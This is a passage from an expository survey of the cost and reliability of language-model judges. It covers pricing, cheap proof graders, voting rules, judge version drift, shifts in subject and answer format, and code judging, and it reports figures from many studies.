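Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and tokens a model writes cost more than tokens it reads. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, give a formula for the cost of judging N solutions once each. With V calls per solution, it becomes

cost = N × V × (α × tokens read + β × tokens written)

where α and β are the prices per token. The judge reads its instructions, the problem, the solution and any reference. It writes a verdict and usually some reasoning, which is billed as output even if the user never sees it. Delay and human checking add costs that the formula leaves out.

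### A worked example

Suppose a generator has written 64 solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and each of the 64,000 prompts to the judge is 2,500 tokens long. A short verdict takes 10 tokens and a reasoned one 5,000. The last column is for 12 reasoned calls per solution, as in the prompt ensemble for proofs. OpenAI's price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page give the November 2026 prices.

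| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Short verdict | Reasoned verdict | 12 reasoned calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $16 | $176 | $2,112 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $326 | $3,520 | $42,240 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,306 | $14,080 | $168,960 |

The most expensive option costs about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Input accounts for 98% of the cost when verdicts are short, and output accounts for 91% when they include reasoning. Prompt caching, a discount on input the provider has already processed, therefore saves little on reasoned verdicts. The ensemble's 12 calls all include the same solution, but caching it on GPT-6.1 Sol would cut their total cost by less than 8%.

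Waiting longer for results saves more money. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists batch jobs, which return results later, at half price, while Fable 5.2's fast mode costs double for up to 2.5 times the speed. The reasoned run with Fable 5.2 could therefore cost from $7,040 to $28,160. A delay is usually acceptable for a benchmark, but it may leave a training run idle until the rewards arrive. An ensemble's 12 calls can run at the same time, so they multiply the cost without adding much delay.

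Human checking can cost more than running the judge. Checking 2% of the verdicts, at five minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost about $5,300, more than the whole reasoned run with GPT-6.1 Sol. Proofs cost even more to check, but *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced IMO-GradingBench and an automatic proof grader, still used human experts for all its main results.

Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the previous version, and Google lists a model whose price will double on 1 January 2027. Prices per token aren't always comparable between model generations either. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens. A study that reports token counts as well as dollars lets readers work out the cost at new prices.

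### Cheap judges of olympiad proofs

A much cheaper judge can be about as accurate as an expensive one, at least when it has a reference proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three open models with two frontier models on IMO-GradingBench, whose proofs cover 30 problems. Each judge saw the problem, a reference proof and the candidate proof, and gave the candidate 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A score of 6 or 7 counts as a pass.

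Grayzel used 200 proofs to choose the cheap models and another 200 for the main comparison. The costs are what OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model hosts, charged in May 2026.

| | Agreement with experts on pass or fail (%) | Cohen's κ | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | 0.72 | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0 | 0.66 | $0.0035 |
| Majority vote of the three open models | 85.5 | 0.67 | $0.0087 |
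| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 0.68 | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0 | 0.65 | $0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 84.0 | 0.66 | $0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5 | 0.57 | $0.0036 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5 | 0 | $0 |

Grayzel counted a cheap judge as "no worse" than a frontier model if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their agreement with experts was entirely above −5 points. GPT-OSS-120B passed against Opus, agreeing with the experts two points more often, with an interval from −2 to +6. DeepSeek and the majority vote also passed against both frontier models, but Gemma was measurably worse than either. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% agreement came from the best of its four runs, though it still passed with its average of 85.1%.

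A five-point margin is fairly generous. Opus disagreed with the experts on 14.5% of proofs, so a judge that disagreed on 19% would be within the margin despite making almost a third more errors. Still, the two cheap judges that passed cost only 1% to 10% as much as the frontier models. The majority vote cost about five times as much as GPT-OSS-120B and was no better.

More reasoning helped some models but not others. Gemini wrote about four times as many reasoning tokens at the high setting but agreed with the experts exactly as often. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest on the exploratory sample.

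The frontier models ran only once, on 200 proofs, so nobody knows how much their results vary. They ranked proofs by quality slightly better than the cheap judges, which may matter if the aim is a graded score. Grayzel makes no claim about judging without a reference, and *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that the smaller models were less accurate in that setting.

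### Unanimity and majority voting

Three judges can pass a proof when at least two accept it or only when all three do. Grayzel ran the open models on all 1,000 proofs, 341 of which the experts had passed:

| | Good proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Precision (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 311 | 107 | 74.4 | 86.3 |
| Unanimity | 265 | 45 | 85.5 | 87.9 |

Requiring a unanimous vote rejects 62 more flawed proofs than a majority vote does, but it also rejects 46 more correct ones. Unanimity suits cases where accepting a flawed proof would have serious consequences, such as announcing a new theorem. A majority vote works as a first filter before human review.

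The judges made many of the same mistakes. DeepSeek accepted 10% of the flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B 18% and Gemma 28%. If these errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same flawed proof only about three times, but they did so 45 times. The scoring scale explains part of this overlap. The experts had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 proofs, but the judges couldn't give those grades and had to choose either 1 or 6.

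Dropping Gemma from the unanimous vote, which left DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B, changed the verdict on only one of the 1,000 proofs. Running GPT-OSS-120B three times and requiring three passes also worked well, with 88.8% agreement on the 200-proof sample. In other work, Laddha and colleagues' three-model juries gained only 0.06 percentage points, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that repeated votes add little when errors are correlated.

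Grayzel predicted that unanimity would be the most accurate rule on the 600 proofs not used in either sample, but it only tied with the alternatives. It again had higher precision than the majority vote, both on these proofs and on the 435 proofs of ProofBench. The ranking of single judges reversed on ProofBench, with Gemma going from worst to best and DeepSeek from best to worst, so Grayzel declines to name one best model. Anyone choosing a cheap judge would therefore benefit from testing several on their own kind of proof. This needn't be expensive, since running all three on ProofBench cost $2.74.

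Repeated calls may be more useful if they do different tasks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares voting, using up to 64 votes per solution, with a procedure that splits the solution into parts, proposes possible errors and checks each one. With a cap on false rejections, the procedure rejected at least as many wrong solutions as voting did with the same token budget, at every budget shown. The comparison probably favors the procedure somewhat, because each result is the best of the settings tried and the procedure had more settings to vary.

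### Judging more or sampling more

The money spent on judging could buy more solutions instead. For problems with short final answers, the generator can write many solutions and submit the most common answer without a judge. This fails when the most common answer is wrong, and more samples then only make that answer more likely to win. A good judge can pick out a correct answer that appears just once. Proofs have no final answer to count, so this kind of voting can't replace judging them.

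Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two approaches at equal computing cost. The same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, wrote S solutions and checked each one V times. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost measured in solutions is

C = S × (1 + λV)

Majority voting involves no checking, so its compute depends only on the number of solutions. If a check is as long as a solution, writing four solutions and checking each eight times takes as much compute as writing 36 solutions. Earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of solutions and ignored the compute used for checking. By that measure, a verifier that checked each solution 32 times needed only a quarter as many solutions as majority voting. But its checks were up to twice as long as a solution, so writing and checking one solution could take as much compute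 as writing 65.

With equal compute, voting did better than checking on small budgets and worse on large ones. The first three rows of the table below are for trained verifiers, and the rest are for prompted judges.

| Model and problems | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
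| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA-Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

On MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, while checking could still benefit from more compute. Checking helped most on hard problems, but the prompted judges' gains were tiny. The tests used 128 MATH problems and 64 from GPQA, so if the percentages are percentage points, those gains come to about two problems each. The formula also leaves out the tokens a model reads, which slightly favours checking because a judge has to read every solution.

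Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between writing solutions and checking them. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split is therefore about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks of each.

QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the table, needed the least extra compute to overtake voting. In a later study of reasoning models, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that rewrites a solution as separate steps, has judges check them and answers only if the steps pass. On 100 GPQA questions, it answered 35% of the time and was right in 87.6% of those cases. Voting over eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens, was right on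 82.9% of the 35 questions where agreement was highest. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be better.

Counting only output tokens again makes judging look cheaper relative to solving, because the pipeline read almost 72,000 tokens per question and a single solving attempt read fewer than 800. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, as in the price table above, the pipeline's budget would pay for about 11 solutions, not eight. Some of that budget also went on work that produced no verdict. In a diagnostic run with a different configuration, 52 of 88 completed problems failed before reaching a judge.

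A judge adds little where voting already works. On part of MATH-500, where the models' first answers were 93% to 97% correct, the pipeline gained at most five points and declined to answer at least 13% of the time. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates problems by whether the majority answer was right. Where the majority was right on GSM8K, voting chose a correct solution 99.7% of the time and a trained verifier did so 92.7% of the time. But across all problems in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the verifier reduced wrong choices from 24.7% to 3.1%.

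Two inexpensive measurements on a labelled sample can show whether a judge is worth paying for: how often the majority answer is right, and how often the judge is right when it solves the problems itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends both. On one of its benchmarks, the verifier was more accurate when it answered the questions itself than when it chose among another model's answers.

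### When saving money changes the verdicts

Switching to a cheaper judge can change a benchmark's scores even if both judges have the same balanced accuracy. As shown earlier, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.85 accepts 60% of the solutions from a generator that is right 60% of the time. A cheaper judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80 has the same balanced accuracy but accepts 65%, so the switch would look like a five-point improvement in the generator.

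Shortening the verdict can have a similar effect. Laddha and colleagues tested small open models as reference-based judges, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 models that could work under both limits, 8 were more accurate on maths with the shorter limit, and 8 were more accurate on general reasoning with the longer one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with the longer limit.

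The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, and the labels depended only on that answer. The judge's task was therefore partly different under the two limits, so the results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse at maths.

Lowering a judge's reasoning effort can make it less accurate on difficult cases even when its average accuracy barely changes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), lowering Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning effort reduced its average accuracy from 96.5% to 96.1%, but its accuracy on ambiguous cases fell from 70.2% to 63.8%. The drop on ambiguous cases represents only nine more errors.

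Another saving is to stop the judge after the first token of its response if that token is a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that this avoided 85.5% of full responses from small open judges. However, the first token gave the wrong verdict on up to 5.5% of the pairs it decided, depending on the judge and task. That error rate may be acceptable for a rough filter, but it's larger than many gaps between models on a leaderboard.

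### When the judge model changes

A provider can also change the judge while the user's code stays the same. OpenAI has model names ending in "latest" for its cybersecurity models, and says it will point these names to newer models as it releases them. A fixed version avoids this until the provider retires it, as Anthropic has done with Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own platform.

A newer version of a model isn't necessarily a stricter or better judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of test cases, but not clearly so on the wider pool. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its comments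 still differed from proposal to proposal, so someone reading a few might not have noticed the problem.

The right response depends on what has changed:

- If all scores have shifted but the order is the same, the old scores can be converted to the new scale.
- If the order has changed, the old work has to be scored again.
- If nearly everything gets the same score, the new judge shouldn't be used for that task.

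Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on test cases to tell these situations apart before switching models. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the procedure also worked on two later pairs of models. The new Mistral could still distinguish good from bad code reviews, so the test cases need to resemble the judge's actual work.

For maths, the test cases can be a fixed set of solutions that people have marked correct or incorrect. If a generator's scores rise, either the generator has improved or the judge has become more lenient. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that these cases distinguish the two explanations, because only a change in the judge can alter its verdicts on them. A small set reveals only large changes. With 100 correct solutions, a true positive rate of 0.90 has a standard error of three percentage points. Running the old and new judges on the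 same solutions, while both are available, makes smaller differences easier to detect.

Downloading an open model protects against its retirement, but results can still vary when the model is used through a hosting service. In Grayzel's four runs on the same 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. Some of this variation was random, and some may have come from OpenRouter sending requests to different hosts. Saving every solution lets a team regrade old results when the judge has to change. In the worked example, regrading with reasoned verdicts from GPT-6.1 Sol would cost another $3,520, or half that as a batch job.

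## When the subject or the answer format changes

A judge validated on maths may be less accurate on chemistry or biology. Researchers often call this domain shift, but the term covers three different changes:

- New knowledge: the judge needs facts or methods that it didn't need before.
- New conventions: the subject has its own rules for what counts as the same answer.
- New format: the judge receives solutions in a different form, or has to give its verdict in one.

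| | Maths | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Is every group with a prime number of elements cyclic? (Yes) | Does copper dissolve in dilute hydrochloric acid? (No) | Can a son inherit an X-linked disease from his father? (No, because he gets his father's Y chromosome) |
| Convention | "log 5" means ln 5 in many university courses, but the base-10 logarithm in many schools | HOOC–COO⁻ and HC₂O₄⁻ are the same ion | *Apis mellifera* and "western honeybee" are the same species |
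| Format | A long solution with several intermediate results replaces a boxed number | A SMILES string, a text code in which ethanol is CCO, replaces a formula | A list of true-or-false statements replaces a single choice |

If a new subject requires knowledge the judge lacks, a reference answer can supply it. If the subject uses a different convention, a sentence in the prompt can specify it, and if the answer format changes, a short program can often convert the answers. These problems overlap, though. For example, a judge needs some chemistry to recognise the same ion in two notations.

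### One generator, four subjects

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares judges and trained verifiers on solutions to 3,989 questions from university courses and competitions, about 1,000 each in maths, chemistry, biology and physics. QwQ-32B wrote all the solutions, which average 4,553 tokens, so differences between subjects can't come from a change of generator. The earlier comparison of answer checkers used VerifyBench-Hard, a subset of an unrelated benchmark also called *VerifyBench* (2025).

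Two annotators labelled each solution against a reference answer, and another person reviewed the labels. Among other conventions, the labelling rules treat systematic and common names for a compound as equivalent, as well as Latin, technical and everyday names in biology. A solution counts as wrong if QwQ derived the right result but gave a different final answer.

All judges saw the question and the reference answer. Li, Li and colleagues varied whether the judge saw the boxed answer or the full solution, and whether its output limit was 8 tokens or about 4,000. The table shows some of the results for full solutions with the longer limit.

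| Accuracy (%) | Maths | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained | 82.78 | 96.18 | 89.96 | 93.98 | 90.86 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, trained | 76.18 | 80.71 | 77.91 | 88.77 | 81.91 |
| general-verifier, trained | 68.77 | 75.13 | 73.09 | 94.32 | 79.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 77.88 | 89.45 | 54.62 | 86.66 | 82.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 70.77 | 88.04 | 81.53 | 95.09 | 84.38 |
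| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 85.39 | 92.61 | 84.34 | 96.99 | 91.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 74.67 | 83.82 | 83.40 | 95.89 | 84.69 |
| Always giving the commoner verdict | 64 | 66 | 55 | 88 | – |

The last row shows the approximate share of solutions that were correct: 36% in maths, 34% in chemistry, 45% in biology and 88% in physics. The paper doesn't report these shares, but they can be worked out from its accuracies and recalls because each published percentage is a fraction of a whole number of solutions.

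Qwen2.5-7B was 35 points less accurate in biology than in chemistry. In biology it was no better than a judge that rejects everything, and in physics it was slightly worse than one that accepts everything. The biology figure is doubtful, however, because the model scored 68.67% in biology with the 8-token limit. The limit should hardly matter, since Qwen2.5-7B gives its verdict without reasoning first, and its accuracy in the other three subjects changed by at most 0.3 points. Biology was its weakest subject under both limits, but the gap may be much smaller than 35 points.

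The output limit had a far larger effect on models that reason before answering. Limited to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 models, R1-Distill-Verifier and general-verifier produced no valid verdicts. Qwen3-14B, the most accurate judge in the table, would therefore be useless in a pipeline that allows only one-word replies. The input format had a much smaller effect on xVerify-9B-C. With the 8-token limit, it was 89.07% accurate overall when it was given only the boxed answer and 90.96% when it was given the full solution.

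### Checking the conclusions against the tables

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers consistently lead in accuracy, while general models recognise more of the correct answers. Their results for full solutions and long output don't support the claim about accuracy. Qwen3-14B had the best overall score, and R1-Distill-Verifier and general-verifier did worse than most of the nine prompted judges. xVerify-9B-C led only in biology, although the paper describes it as also leading in chemistry and physics. A smaller xVerify model scored slightly higher in chemistry, and seven models scored higher in physics.

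Qwen3-14B's lead is also uncertain. The biology percentages are consistent with a test of 249 solutions, not the thousand or so in the benchmark, so biology counts for only about 8% of the overall score. If all four subjects counted equally, xVerify-9B-C would lead by 90.7% to 89.8%. All the judges used xVerify's prompt, which may have favoured the xVerify models.

Some of the recall figures, which give the share of correct solutions accepted, seem to be in the wrong rows. In maths, xVerify-0.5B-I has a recall of 64.92% with short output and 54.14% with long output, while xVerify-9B-C has the same two figures reversed. The same swap occurs in every other subject. Both models reply with only a verdict whatever the output limit, and the other two xVerify models have identical recalls in both tables, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The 2025 preprint of *VerifyBench* has the same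 figures in the same places.

The physics results suggest that the long-output table is correct. xVerify-9B-C's accuracy and recall in the short-output table are possible only if it rejected 122 incorrect physics solutions, but the percentages imply that there were only 121. The 9-billion-parameter model is therefore probably the better of the two at recognising correct answers, as expected. Qwen2.5-7B's recall is also suspect, because in both chemistry and physics it differs by more than 11 points between the tables while accuracy is identical. Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy is misreported as 81.20%, although its subject scores imply about 85.3%.

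The preprint's conclusion was better supported in one respect, because it gave trained verifiers the advantage in "precision", which the published version changed to "accuracy". Neither version reports precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct), but it can be calculated from the counts. It was about 94% for xVerify-9B-C and 90% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B accepted more of the correct solutions, 93.7% compared with 88.7%. For these two models, the trained verifier was therefore stricter and about equally accurate. That doesn't hold for trained verifiers in general, since general-verifier's precision was only about 74%.

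### Why a gap between subjects doesn't prove failed transfer

The accuracies in the table depend on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions as well as on how well a judge's skill transfers to each subject. Qwen3-14B was most accurate in physics, at 97%, largely because 88% of the physics solutions were correct and it accepted nearly all of those. It rejected only 86% of the incorrect physics solutions, compared with about 91% in chemistry.

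Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mix of correct and incorrect answers, but the subjects may still differ in how hard the questions are, what form the answers take and how reliable the labels are. A long algebraic expression can be harder to compare with a reference than the name of an enzyme, even for a judge that is better at maths than biology. All four xVerify models did worst in maths, although maths was one of the four types of question in their training data, so unfamiliarity with the subject doesn't explain the result.

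To show that a trained verifier's skill failed to transfer to another subject, we need its base model's scores in both subjects. Suppose a verifier trained on maths scores 90% in maths and 80% in biology, and its base model scores 80% and 65%. The verifier is ten points worse in biology, but training helped more there, by 15 points instead of ten. If the base model had scored 80% in both, training would have added ten points in maths and nothing in biology, which would be good evidence of failed transfer.

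A prompted judge has no such base model to compare with, and its training data is mostly undisclosed, so users can see from a gap between subjects where it needs more checking, but not why. The gap may not hold for other generators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the accuracies of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were within half a point of each other on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. But two judges put Qwen 2.5 ahead by about four points, so a judge's error can vary between generators within a single subject.

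### A current judge in materials science

The judges in those *VerifyBench* tables are open models from 2024 and 2025. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested a much newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about perovskite solar cells, which absorb light with a particular family of crystals. Typical questions ask for the efficiency of a cell in one paper, or for the median efficiency of all cells made in a certain way.

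A program computed the answers to 755 such questions from a database of 45,441 devices. Qwen3-14B answered each question six times, once from memory and five times with different tools for searching the literature or the database. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges graded the answers with the reference answer and a rule for how close a number had to be, with the retrieved material but no reference, or with neither the reference nor the retrieved material.

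| | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Reported accuracy (%; true value 20.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, reference | 0.1 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 8.9 | 33.2 | 20.8 |
| Opus 5.5, neither | 11.1 | 30.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, reference | 10.3 | 16.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, retrieved material | 30.1 | 40.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, neither | 45.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
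| Qwen3-8B, reference | 17.0 | 7.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, retrieved material | 25.6 | 44.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, neither | 58.0 | 22.4 | 62.1 |

Opus 5.5 had little trouble with the specialised subject when it had the reference, but without it, it rejected almost a third of the correct answers. This was more a lack of data than a failure to understand materials science, because no expert could say from memory what the median efficiency of hundreds of cells is. Giving Opus up to eight retrieved passages barely helped, since a few passages can't show the median of a whole literature. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, its agreement with the truth was close to chance without a reference (κ of at most 0.09) but rose to at least 0.90 with one.

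Opus accepted 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper when it didn't have the retrieved passages, and still accepted 30% when it did. A paper may report a record solar cell alongside several weaker ones, so a wrong answer can be a figure that appears in the right paper. Unstated conventions also caused trouble, because a question may not say whether the "highest efficiency" includes cells that stack several light-absorbing layers, or measurements under indoor light. A judge that has the reference answer doesn't need to know the convention.

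The most accurate system answered by querying the database, and its mistakes were the hardest for Opus to catch. Without a reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. It estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. When Opus could see the queries and their results, it accepted only 26% of the wrong answers. The queries revealed some errors that were not visible in the final answer, such as calculating a mean instead of a median, or using a filter that mixed lead-free tin cells with cells containing both tin and lead.

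The two Qwen judges did much worse. Without a reference, both gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had also generated those answers, so the judges may have accepted them partly because they would have generated similar ones.

When it had the reference, Qwen3-14B also did worse here than in *VerifyBench*, accepting 83% of the correct answers compared with 94%. The drop can't be attributed to the subject alone, because Han and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model and many answers were numbers with a stated tolerance.

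Several other studies from 2026 support the use of judges in science, mostly for narrower tasks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts relabel samples of the decisions made by its judges, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-4.1. On all three scores it checked, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), a biology benchmark, compared three experts with a judge that had reference answers, and found the judge an acceptable substitute for a human marker. However, matching the level of agreement between experts is a low bar if the experts often disagree, and neither result covers judging without a reference.

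The errors a judge must catch also vary by subject. *ScienceArena* (2026), which checked its judge against grading by olympiad gold medallists, describes where models lose marks. In physics they misread graphs or apply a formula outside the conditions where it holds. In chemistry they get the exact structure of a molecule wrong, including the arrangement of its atoms in space. In biology they usually know the facts but assess sets of statements against the data inconsistently. A judge validated on algebra slips has therefore not been tested on most of these mistakes. Testing once per subject is not enough either, because within physics a judge's validity depends strongly on the assessment format (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, 2026).

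### Judging code

Computer code changes the knowledge, the conventions and the format all at once, but it makes labelling easy, because a program either passes a set of tests or fails. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, used this to build 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to competition programming problems. The benchmark has three tasks:

- choosing the program that solves a problem
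- choosing the repair that fixes a faulty program
- choosing the unit test with the right expected output for its input

The 26 judges couldn't run code. They judged each pair in both orders, and their accuracy is the average over the two, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a mean of 82.1% over the three tasks, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 79.9%. Models that didn't reason at length scored below 60%, including two trained specially for judging, Prometheus-14B and the 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught evaluator.

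The benchmark also allows the comparison with a base model that tests of transfer need and that ThinkPRM's results on physics and code lacked. Three of the models started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and then received different training:

| Accuracy (%) | Further training | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-14B | judging | 65.5 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
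| DeepCoder-14B | writing code | 65.9 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | solving maths, then code | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

Training as a judge didn't help on code overall, and it made the model worse at judging unit tests. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 lost even more, scoring 62.6% compared with 67.7% for its base model. Jiang and colleagues suggest the training data for judges contains too little code and mostly reflects general human preferences. By contrast, training AceReason-Nemotron to solve problems raised its judging accuracy by nine points.

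The prompts may account for part of this. The specially trained judges used their developers' own prompts, while the general models had to write their own solution before comparing the candidates. This favors models that are good at solving problems. RM-R1 might have done better with that step, or AceReason-Nemotron worse without it.

*CodeJudgeBench* also shows that the format affects judges' accuracy even when the program stays the same. Twelve judges averaged 71.4% when they saw the generator's whole response, 70.3% when they saw only the code, and 69.3% when the code had no comments. Comments don't affect whether a program passes its tests, but they can make a mistake easier to spot by explaining what the programmer intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was slightly more accurate with the code alone.

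When QwQ-32B scored the programs separately from 1 to 5, it gave the correct program the higher score in 46.1% of pairs, the incorrect one in 7.3%, and both the same score in the remaining 46.6%. When it compared the two programs directly, it chose the correct one 76.9% of the time. Most of this 31-point difference came from the ties. Breaking them at random would have raised the accuracy of separate scoring to 69.4%, about seven points below direct comparison.

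### Predicting when a verdict on code is wrong

If a judge's accuracy falls in a new setting, it would help to know which of its verdicts to distrust. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) looked for signals that would identify them in two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote programs and then judged its own work with a single word, "Yes" or "No".

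These verdicts were not very accurate to begin with. On the same set of problems, Qwen3-Coder's balanced accuracy was 73.8% for Python programs but only 63.8% for C++ and 64.4% for Java. GPT-OSS stayed between 57% and 66% in all three languages. Each model wrote new programs in each language, so its mistakes may also have changed.

The simplest signal is confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict. Other signals come from the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model just before it answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the verdict is right. A "value probe" reads only six numbers derived from the hidden state. The researchers found them by copying parts of the hidden state from one case to another and looking for the part that made the model switch its verdict.

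The next table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at telling them apart. In the language columns, the probes were trained on one programming language and tested on either the same language or another. In the benchmark columns, they were trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and tested on either LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks.

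| AUROC for the verdict | Same language | New language | Same benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Coder: probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder: value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS: confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS: probe | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS: value probe | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

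In familiar settings, the model's hidden state predicted whether a verdict was right much better than its stated confidence did. Some of that advantage remained when the language changed. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe transferred best, beating the best rival method by 0.04 on average, but it had no such advantage for GPT-OSS. On a new benchmark, the ordinary probes did no better than chance. None of the signals transferred reliably between benchmarks, so a probe trained on competition problems shouldn't be used to decide which verdicts to trust on practical tasks.

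Campos and colleagues also used the signals to predict whether the program itself was correct, ignoring the verdict. These predictions transferred better. The probe's score for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.88 to 0.79 on a new language, while the score for the probability of "Yes", which needs no training, stayed at about 0.76. For GPT-OSS, the probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.69, and no trained method was significantly better than the probability of "Yes".

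High values like these can mislead because a predictor can reach them without examining the program. Suppose nine of ten programs for an easy problem are correct, and one of ten for a hard problem. A predictor that gives all the easy problem's programs the same high score and all the hard problem's programs the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one for either problem.

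Much of the probes' success came from differences between problems. A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state before the model had written any code scored 0.89, the same as one that read it while the model was judging the finished program. When only programs for the same problem were compared, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. The signals can therefore help decide which problems need proper testing, but they are little help in picking the best of several programs for the same problem.

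Having the model reason before it answers is another way to improve its verdicts, and it doesn't require access to the model's hidden state, which is unavailable for closed models. On a sample of 498 programs, GPT-OSS had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% when it answered at once and 67.8% when it reasoned first, which took about 1,100 tokens per program. Reasoning also made the probability of "Yes" a better guide to whether the program was correct, raising the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73. Campos and colleagues point out that this is still below the trained methods, which scored 0.76 to 0.86 in a familiar language. In a new language, however, the trained methods scored only 0.67 to 0.71. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but reasoning may be at least as good as a probe when the language is unfamiliar.

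## When the solutions come from other models

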